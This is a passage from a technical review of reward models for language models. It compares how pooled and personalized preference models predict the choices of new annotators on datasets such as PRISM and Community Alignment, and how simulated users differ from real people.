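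The results for Mexico suggest that a strong pooled model can still miss many local preferences. Tuning raised Tülu 3's score there only from 51.6% to 52.2%, while the smaller model reached 60.9% after tuning. The Mexican participants' choices were therefore more predictable than Tülu 3's score suggests.

These country results are uncertain because each test included few people. Oh and colleagues included countries with more than 20 participants and held out 15% of the participants for testing, so the smallest test groups may have had only three or four people. All the data were in English, so they exclude Mexicans and Chileans who use chatbots only in Spanish.

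The study also can't show whether accuracy is lower for people outside the populations that reward models usually learn from. Oh and colleagues left out the United States and Britain because they considered those countries to represent majority opinion. Scoring the same models on American and British participants would have provided a comparison. The maximum possible accuracy is unknown, since no two PRISM participants rated the same item.

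*WorldPM* (2025) trained separate preference models on data from StackExchange, Reddit, Quora and HelpSteer2, then tested each model on the other sources. Among the forums, the StackExchange model generalized best. The people, topics and kinds of response all differed between sources, so the test can't isolate the effect of new annotators.

Language models that act as judges also give the same verdict whoever is asking. Jha compared three of them with the two groups of MultiPref annotators, and all three agreed more often with the crowdworkers' majority than with the experts', by 3.7 to 6.9 points. These figures cover only pairs where the judge gave the same answer after Jha swapped the order of the responses. Across all pairs, the differences were 2.2 to 4.3 points, and two of the three intervals touched zero. A judge may therefore look more accurate with one group of annotators than with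 another, though Jha did not test whether reward models trained on one group show the same pattern.

Missing information about annotators makes better tests difficult. *Rejected Dialects* (2025), which examines bias against African American Language in reward models, notes that for most reward datasets, outsiders can learn little about the annotators.

Some newer data do include these details. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) describes 174,000 votes from the HUMAINE leaderboard, with each voter's age, country, ethnicity and political affiliation. The paper's 15-model subset includes 3,740 votes from Democrats and 2,998 from Republicans. A developer could train on votes from one party's supporters and test on votes from the other's, but would also need the prompts and responses that the voters saw.

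Community Alignment already includes both the text and the annotators' countries. A developer could leave every annotator from India out of training, for example, and compare the model's accuracy on their choices with its accuracy on new items from annotators in the training data. Testing only on English items would avoid mistaking a change of language for a difference in preferences.

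## What happened to reward models that adapt to each person

A pooled reward model can predict new people's choices well on average and still be wrong about a minority every time. A personalized reward model could serve that minority if it can learn their preferences from the few choices a newcomer is likely to make. Ten choices have been enough for a clear improvement with simulated people, but with real people, personalized models have usually beaten pooled ones by about a point, if at all.

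### Shared features and personal weights

Three research groups published nearly the same design in 2025. Barreto and colleagues call it a reward-feature model. The score that person h gives to response y is a weighted sum of d features:

$$r_h(x,y)=\sum_{k=1}^{d} w_{h,k}\,\phi_k(x,y)$$

Each feature φ_k describes the response and has the same value for everyone. The weight w_{h,k} is how much person h likes or dislikes that feature. Suppose there are two features, conciseness and warmth. Response A scores 2 for conciseness and 0 for warmth, and response B scores 1 and 3. Someone with weights of 1 for conciseness and 0.2 for warmth gives A a total of 2.0 and B 1.6, so under the Bradley-Terry formula they have a 60% chance of choosing A. Someone with weights of 0.2 and 1 gives A 0.4 and B 3.2, and has a 94% chance of choosing B.

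To train the model, developers need to know which annotator made each choice. They take a pretrained language model, replace its last layer with d outputs, one for each feature, and give each annotator d weights. Training adjusts the features and weights together to predict the annotators' choices. Nobody specifies the features in advance, so a learned feature may not correspond to anything with a name.

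The developers then freeze the features. When a newcomer compares a few pairs of responses, they fit only that person's weights, by minimizing

$$-\sum_i \log\sigma\big(w_h\cdot[\phi(x_i,y_i^{+})-\phi(x_i,y_i^{-})]\big)$$

where y⁺ is the response the newcomer chose and y⁻ the one they rejected. This is logistic regression, a standard method that cannot get stuck in a second-best solution. It also cannot add a feature. If none of the training annotators cared whether an answer cites sources, the model had no reason to learn that feature, and no set of weights can express a newcomer's liking for it.

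Ten choices are too few to determine 32 weights, because many different combinations fit them equally well. The methods differ mainly in how they deal with this:

- LoRe, by Bose and colleagues, requires each person's weights to be zero or more and to add up to one.
- Meta Reward Modeling, the method in *One Adapts to Any*, learns a good starting point for the weights. Training treats each annotator as a newcomer, adjusts the weights on a tenth of that person's choices and tests them on the rest. It then changes the starting point and the features so that the next adjustment works better, with extra emphasis on people the model predicts badly.
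- Choi, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *CoPL*, fit no weights for newcomers. Their model has a learned code for each known person. It finds people who liked the same responses as the newcomer and averages their codes, counting those who best match the newcomer's choices most heavily.
- SynthesizeMe, by Ryan and colleagues, puts a written description of the person and some of their earlier choices into the model's input.

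### Ten choices from a simulated newcomer

Barreto and colleagues tested their model on simulated people. They defined 13 measurable features of a response, including its length, the number of adverbs and the number of synonyms of words in the prompt. Each simulated person either likes or dislikes each feature, which allows 8,192 different people, and always chooses the response with the higher total. In the main comparison, each person had a 70% chance of liking each feature.

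The model learned 32 features of its own from the choices of 60 simulated annotators, without access to these 13. It then adapted to 500 new people and predicted their choices on new prompts, which makes this a double split with adaptation examples.

| Choices from each new person | Accuracy on their other choices |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8% |
| 3 | 57.5% |
| 5 | 58.9% |
| 10 | 70.5% |
| 30 | 76.6% |
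| 90 | 79.0% |

A pooled model trained on the same annotators scored 62.6%. With ten choices from a new person, the personalized model was about eight points better, but with five or fewer it was worse. A product should therefore use pooled scores until a new user has made enough choices. Even with 90 choices, the personalized model scored well below the maximum, which is 100% because these people never contradict themselves.

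Adapting an ordinary pooled model did not work. The researchers kept its features and fitted a new last layer for each newcomer, which scored 62.9%, practically the same as no adaptation. They infer that a model trained without information about who made each choice does not learn the features on which people differ. The comparison is not quite even, because this version had to fit 1,024 weights, rather than 32, from ten choices. Two nonlinear versions scored 55.4% and 52.4%, and stayed below the pooled model even with 100 choices per person.

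The researchers also gave ten of each newcomer's choices to two language models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, and asked them to predict the next one. Both did about as well as guessing. One likely reason is that they judged the responses by their own standards of quality, which have little to do with how many adverbs a response contains. To check this, the researchers simulated a person who always prefers the response with the higher helpfulness rating. Gemini predicted this person's choices 63.4% of the time without examples and 62.0% with ten, which is well above chance but shows no gain from the examples. Both models date from 2024, so the result is weak evidence of how today's much stronger models would do.

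To test whether predicting people's choices leads to better answers, the researchers generated 40 responses to each test prompt and had the pooled and personalized models each select the response it scored highest. The simulated newcomers preferred the personalized model's selection more often, and its lead grew with the number of responses to choose from.

In another experiment, the training annotators came from a population with different tastes from the newcomers'. Accuracy fell for both models, but much more for the pooled one. A few choices from the newcomer can therefore make up for some of the difference between annotators and users, at least when both groups care about the same features.

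Because adverb counts are an odd basis for choosing an answer, Barreto and colleagues ran a second set of tests in which existing reward models stood in for people and made the choices. They used eight reward models on one dataset and ten on another. They held out one reward model at a time, trained on the others, and adapted to the held-out one with 50 of its choices. The personalized model matched or beat the pooled model in most cases, but the gains were smaller and less consistent than in the first tests.

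The reward models mostly agreed, so the researchers kept only pairs on which at least three disagreed with the majority. The results therefore describe contested pairs, where personalization can help most. Each dataset also had only eight or ten "people", too few to show how well the method would work across a population.

The researchers conjecture that real individuals would benefit more, because each reward model was trained on many people's choices and so averages away much of what makes individuals different. That is plausible, but real people are also less consistent than reward models, which would reduce the benefit.

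### Accuracy for known and new people

Several papers have compared personalized models on known and new people. The next table gives these models' accuracy on new items and a pooled model's accuracy on the same new people.

| Method | Test people | Choices per new person | Known people | New people | Pooled model, new people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRe | Simulated, PersonalLLM | 9 | 94.6% | 93.6% | 87.2% |
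| CoPL, two groups | Simulated | 8 | 63.8% | 63.9% | 62.8% |
| CoPL, four groups | Simulated | 16 | 62.6% | 61.6% | 55.7% |
| Group Preference Optimization | Simulated, PersonalLLM | 30, 100 or 300 | Plotted | Plotted | Plotted |
| LoRe | Real, Reddit TL;DR | 50 | 66.2% | 66.7% | 64.3% |
| Meta Reward Modeling | Real, Reddit TL;DR | 50 | 69.0% | 69.5% | 68.2% |
| LoRe, as published | Real, PRISM | About 4 | 71.0% | 71.0% | 61.0% |
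| LoRe, repeated in 2026 | Real, PRISM | About 3 conversations | 63.0% | 63.1% | 64.2% |
| Meta Reward Modeling | Real, PRISM | About 3 conversations | 64.8% | 64.9% | 64.2% |
| SynthesizeMe | Real, PRISM | About 15 | Not tested | 64.0% | 63.5% |
| SynthesizeMe | Real, Chatbot Arena | About 5 | Not tested | 72.2% | 71.5% |

The annotator gap is at most about one point in every row with both figures. A small gap alone is weak evidence that a model adapts well to new people, because a model that learns nothing about individuals treats known and new people alike and so also has a small gap. The gain over the pooled model shows whether adaptation helped.

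For simulated newcomers, the gain reached six points in two of the three rows with figures. For real newcomers, it was 0.5 to 2.4 points, excluding the two conflicting results for LoRe on PRISM. The 2.4-point gain was over a weak pooled model. When *One Adapts to Any* repeated the Reddit comparison, both models did better and LoRe's lead shrank to 0.6 points.

Bose and colleagues reported that LoRe beat the pooled model by ten points on new PRISM participants, but when the experiment was repeated, LoRe scored one point lower than the pooled model. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* identifies a likely cause in the code released with LoRe. The code stored each chosen response as ordinary text but each rejected response as a list, which added brackets and quotation marks to the rejected responses. A model could therefore identify the chosen response from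 the punctuation alone.

With this code, the researchers measured an accuracy of about 98% on held-out choices, which fell to about 59% after they formatted both responses the same way. LoRe's developers told them privately that the bug had affected the published accuracies. How much it affected the published 71% is unclear, since that figure is far below 98%, but the 71% should not count as evidence that four choices from a new person are enough. Holding out annotators could not have exposed the error, because the brackets marked the rejected response for both known and new people.

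Bose and colleagues found an annotator gap on PRISM of about six points for VPL, which condenses a person's choices into a code, and twelve for PAL, which describes each person as a mixture of a few typical people. *One Adapts to Any* repeated the test and found gaps of under one point for both methods, neither of which beat the pooled model on new people.

The best version of Meta Reward Modeling in *One Adapts to Any* scored 65.2% on new PRISM participants, but it used a newer off-the-shelf reward model to represent the responses. The table gives the version built on the older reward model, which the pooled model also uses. That version beat the pooled model on new people by only 0.7 points on PRISM and 1.3 on Reddit summaries.

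That lead depended on the learned starting point. Without it, accuracy on new PRISM participants fell from 64.9% to 63.1%, below the pooled model. Fitting weights to a few choices can evidently reduce accuracy if nothing keeps the weights close to what most people like. Even with the learned starting point, the method was only 37.9% accurate for the worst-predicted tenth of new participants, although part of that shortfall reflects random error in small individual samples.

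Ryan and colleagues tested SynthesizeMe only on new people. Its descriptions and examples helped a large language model predict those people's choices without any fine-tuning, raising accuracy from 56.7% to 62.0% on Chatbot Arena and from 54.4% to 57.8% on PRISM. But a fine-tuned pooled reward model of the same size scored higher, at 71.5% and 63.5%. Adding SynthesizeMe's input to the fine-tuned model improved it in three of six configurations, always by less than the margin of error.

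The pooled model had two advantages in this comparison. It trained on the full datasets, including data from many people with too few choices for personalization, and it had access to the test people's earlier choices. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about which approach is better for a new person.

More choices did seem to help SynthesizeMe. On Chatbot Arena, as the number of earlier choices increased from two to fifteen, accuracy without fine-tuning rose by about 0.8 points per choice. But for each number of choices, the researchers included only people who had made at least that many. People who had made fifteen choices may have been easier to predict than people who had made two.

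### Why simulated newcomers are easier to predict

The results for Group Preference Optimization (GPO) show that success with simulated people can carry over poorly. GPO trains a small network to predict a person's next choice from their earlier ones. Dong and colleagues found that with 30 to 300 choices from each new simulated person, GPO performed almost as well as a model trained on that person's full data, about 100,000 choices. Giving each new person the model of the most similar known person worked only slightly better than using a pooled model.

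GPO's advantage disappeared when it was tested on real new people. In *One Adapts to Any*, it scored 64.2% on new PRISM participants, the same as the pooled model. In Ryan and colleagues' benchmark, it scored 56.5% with a mid-sized language model, compared with 64.3% for the pooled model. These tests offered fewer choices per person, which may partly explain the weaker results. But the simulated people also differed from real ones in ways that made their preferences easier to learn.

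Choi and colleagues simulated 10,000 annotators, split into two or four equal groups. Everyone in a group ranks responses by the same quality, such as helpfulness or honesty, so a new person in the two-group test has exactly the same preferences as about 5,000 people in the training data.

Adapting to such a person only requires working out which group they belong to. Accuracy figures for the pooled model imply that the two groups disagreed on about half of the test pairs. If they also disagreed on about half of the pairs that newcomers judged, the chance that they agreed on all eight pairs, leaving no way to tell them apart, was about 0.3%. Real newcomers do not fall into a few types, and one of their preferences reveals less about the others.

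The experiment does show how personalization can help when groups disagree. The pooled model scored 74.5% on pairs where the two groups agreed, but 49.9%, no better than guessing, on pairs where they disagreed. On the latter, CoPL did about as well as a model told which group each person belonged to. Averaged over both kinds of pair, CoPL's lead was only one or two points.

Borrowing from similar people can also work better than fitting a new code. In the four-group test, CoPL's weighted average of known people's codes scored 61.6% on newcomers, compared with 59.2% for a code fitted directly to each newcomer's 16 choices and 59.9% for an unweighted average. This advantage may depend on having thousands of near-identical people to borrow from.

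Bose and colleagues created each simulated person by mixing ten reward models, with weights that were zero or more and added up to one. LoRe assumes that people's preferences have exactly this form. Barreto and colleagues' simulated people also added up features, as their model does. Such tests show that a method can recover the kind of preferences it was designed for, but a real person's preferences may not fit that form. For example, someone may like long answers about history and short ones about cooking.

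The pairs were also easier. For each prompt, Bose and colleagues took eight responses and paired the one a simulated person scored highest with the one that person scored lowest, whereas real annotators often have to choose between two similar responses. This difference helps explain why even the pooled model scored 87% on simulated newcomers, compared with 61% to 64% on PRISM.

Dong and colleagues point out that synthetic preferences are perfectly consistent by construction. They argue that personalization can add at most the difference between a pooled model's accuracy and the consistency of individual people. The earlier formula for a pooled model's highest possible accuracy also applies to one person answering the same question twice, if the two answers are independent and the person's tastes have not changed.

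The ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated their own choices 68% of the time. At that rate, even a perfect model of each person would score between 68% and 80%, depending on whether the inconsistency is concentrated in a few items or spread evenly. Pooled models already score about 64% on PRISM. The comparison is rough because the datasets differ and the sample of ten is tiny, but it suggests that there may be much less to gain from adapting to each person than results from simulated people suggest.

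Dong and colleagues measured the share of pairs on which at least one person disagreed with the others. It was 100% for P-SOUPS, whose simulated people were deliberately given opposite tastes, 87% for PersonalLLM, and 49% for five real annotators of Reddit summaries. For known people, personalization helped most on P-SOUPS and least on the Reddit data, where almost all the methods, including the pooled model, did about equally well.

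An average can still hide a large benefit for a few people. One simulated person in PersonalLLM agreed with the majority only 33% of the time. The pooled model failed to capture this person's preferences, a model trained only on their choices succeeded, and a method that shared information among people partly succeeded. A test on real newcomers should therefore report results separately for people with unusual tastes, when there are enough of them.

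Adaptation can also do harm that a test of preference accuracy would miss. When Dong and colleagues fine-tuned an existing reward model on the choices of individual people from the two simulated datasets, its scores on safety and reasoning tests fell by up to 20%. Fine-tuning on the Reddit annotators' choices lowered the scores only a little. A reward-feature model might be less vulnerable because its shared features stay fixed, but unusual weights could still favor unsafe answers.

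### Tests with one query per person

To test adaptation, a benchmark needs at least two separate choices by the same person, one to learn from and one to predict. A benchmark with a single query per person can supply a written profile and test whether a model follows it, but it can't show whether the model would have inferred those preferences from the person's past behavior.

When each person has answered only a single query, splitting the responses to it between adaptation and testing doesn't show whether a model has learned preferences that apply to other queries. If someone ranks four answers to a question about tax, a model can learn from some of the pairs that they liked the answer with a worked example, and then predict the remaining pairs correctly. It has learned which answer the person preferred, and perhaps something about what they like in answers about tax, but the test doesn't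 show whether they also like worked examples in answers about gardening.

Few Chatbot Arena visitors made enough comparisons to adapt a reward model to them. PRISM participants had several conversations, but many of their comparisons come from the same one. Ryan and colleagues note that fifteen comparisons by an Arena visitor may cover fifteen different subjects, whereas a PRISM participant usually made several on each subject. Studies of adaptation should therefore report the number of separate queries as well as the number of comparisons.

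### One person's parameters and another's

If a model has learned what distinguishes Ana from other people, Ana's parameters should predict her choices better than Chen's parameters do. *Reward Basis Decomposition* makes this comparison on PRISM and on Community Alignment, the public dataset with annotators from five countries. Its model splits each person's weights into a part that everyone shares and a personal deviation:

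$$w_u=\bar{w}+\delta_u$$

Setting every deviation δ_u to zero turns the model into a pooled one, so the researchers can measure how much of its accuracy comes from what people have in common and how much from their differences. Unlike LoRe, the model allows negative weights, so it can represent one person disliking what another likes.

| Data | Advantage of a person's own parameters over a random other person's |
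|---|---|
| 60 simulated people | About 40 points |
| PRISM | About 0 points |
| Community Alignment | About 0 points |

On one set of simulated data, a person's own parameters predicted 91% of their held-out choices, while one set shared by everyone predicted 52%, so the method can find individual preferences when they are strong and conflicting. On the real data, swapping one person's parameters for another's made almost no difference.

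The personal deviations added almost nothing on Community Alignment either. The test covered 200 English-speaking annotators with at least 50 pairs each and a median of 225. An off-the-shelf reward model predicted 64% of their held-out choices, and the new model predicted 67%. Setting all the deviations to zero changed the result by less than a tenth of a point, so nearly all of the improvement came from the shared part. LoRe scored about 61% on the same data after fitting 99.5% of its training choices, a sign that it had memorized them.

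The researchers found no benefit even among the 37 annotators with at least 250 pairs, which suggests that too little data per person was not the cause. The model's penalty on large deviations was not the cause either, because removing it did not help.

The researchers also tested the model on new people. They trained it on 140 of the Community Alignment annotators, froze the shared part, and fitted a deviation for each of the other 60 from 5, 10, 25 or 50 of that person's choices. The adapted model never beat the shared part alone. It was 1.2 points worse with five choices, and the gap gradually closed with more.

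The shared part beat the off-the-shelf model by 2.9 points on the 60 newcomers, about the same as its three-point lead on known annotators. A developer with this data would have gained from training on other people's choices, but not from asking newcomers for their own.

To check whether the null result arose because PRISM has too few choices per person, the researchers planted an artificial preference in its data. They divided participants into two groups with opposite tastes and altered the numerical representations of the responses to match. Accuracy rose from 54% to 83%, and individual parameters did much better than shared ones. PRISM therefore has enough data to reveal a strong preference of this kind, although the researchers acknowledge that real preferences could be weaker or take another form.

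This check also can't show whether the model's representations contain the information on which real people differ, because the researchers planted the artificial preference directly in them. These representations are fixed and come from a pooled reward model. In Barreto and colleagues' simulation, features learned without regard to who was choosing were useless for adaptation. LoRe and Meta Reward Modeling also started from fixed representations in their tests on real people, so all three methods may have been limited in the same way.

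A more demanding test would train the whole network on real choices with the annotators' codes, as Barreto and colleagues did with simulated choices, and then swap the new people's parameters in the same way. If a person's own parameters still did no better than someone else's, it would be much harder to attribute that result to the representations.

### PRISM-X and the people who came back

The strongest evidence that personalization can please real people comes from *PRISM-X* (Kirk and colleagues), in which 530 PRISM participants returned after two years to judge finished language models. The study therefore tests the answers people receive, not only a reward model's predictions.

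One model was tuned on everyone's pooled earlier choices. A second, personalized model also used the participants' learned codes, which combine shared components with personal weights. The participants compared both with a base model that lacked this tuning.

| Model | Average rating compared with the base model |
|---|---|
| Pooled | +4.33 points |
| Personalized | +5.78 points |

Three quarters of the personalized model's improvement thus didn't require distinguishing between people. The personal codes were associated with a further 1.45 points. As in the reward model tests, learning from the whole group helped more than adapting to individuals, but here the personal part did add something.

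The two-year gap makes the result more convincing for people whose data was used in training. A model that had learned only a person's passing mood, or the subject they asked about in the first study, would have been of little use to them by then. A company that keeps its customers for years could reasonably take this as evidence that their old choices remain useful.

The test on the 530 people who returned measured generalization to the same users at a later date, not to new people. All 530 had supplied training data, so each already had a personal code, whereas a newcomer would have received the generic code. The 530 were just over a third of the original 1,500, and they may have been more interested in AI or steadier in their tastes than those who did not return.

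Researchers could test the method on newcomers by recruiting people who had never taken part in PRISM and asking each to make a few choices. They would keep the shared components fixed, fit only the personal weights to those choices, and have these people rate the same three models on new questions. If the personalized model kept its 1.45-point lead over the pooled one, the benefit would extend to people outside the training data. Repeating the study with different numbers of initial choices would show how many a newcomer has to make.

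### Simulated users and real favorites

Recruiting hundreds of newcomers is expensive, so developers may want to simulate them with a language model. Kirk and colleagues tested how well simulated users reproduced real participants' judgments. The simulated user picked the same favorite model as the real person in 40.1% of trials, while the participants' own consistency was 68.8%.

The second figure is the fairer standard, since nobody can expect a simulation to match people more closely than they match themselves. The simulated users fell 28.7 points short of it, so human inconsistency accounts for only part of the mismatch, and the rest comes from the simulation.

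In a test on simulated newcomers, this adds a second source of error to the model's own. A personalized system that perfectly predicted each simulated user's favorite would score 100%, yet it would name the real person's favorite only 40.1% of the time. Adding more simulated users would make the score more precise but wouldn't bring it closer to the system's accuracy on real people. The error could also favor one method over another, because a system that adapts well to a language model's simulation of a person may adapt badly to the real person.

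Simulated newcomers are still useful for finding faults before a study with real ones. The developer knows their true preferences and can check whether a method recovers them. If it doesn't, real data is unlikely to fix the problem. *Reward Basis Decomposition* uses its 60 simulated people this way. A simulation can also show roughly how the number of choices affects adaptation under stated assumptions, as Barreto and colleagues' experiment did. Measuring how accurate a product will be for its new users requires real people whose choices were not used in training.
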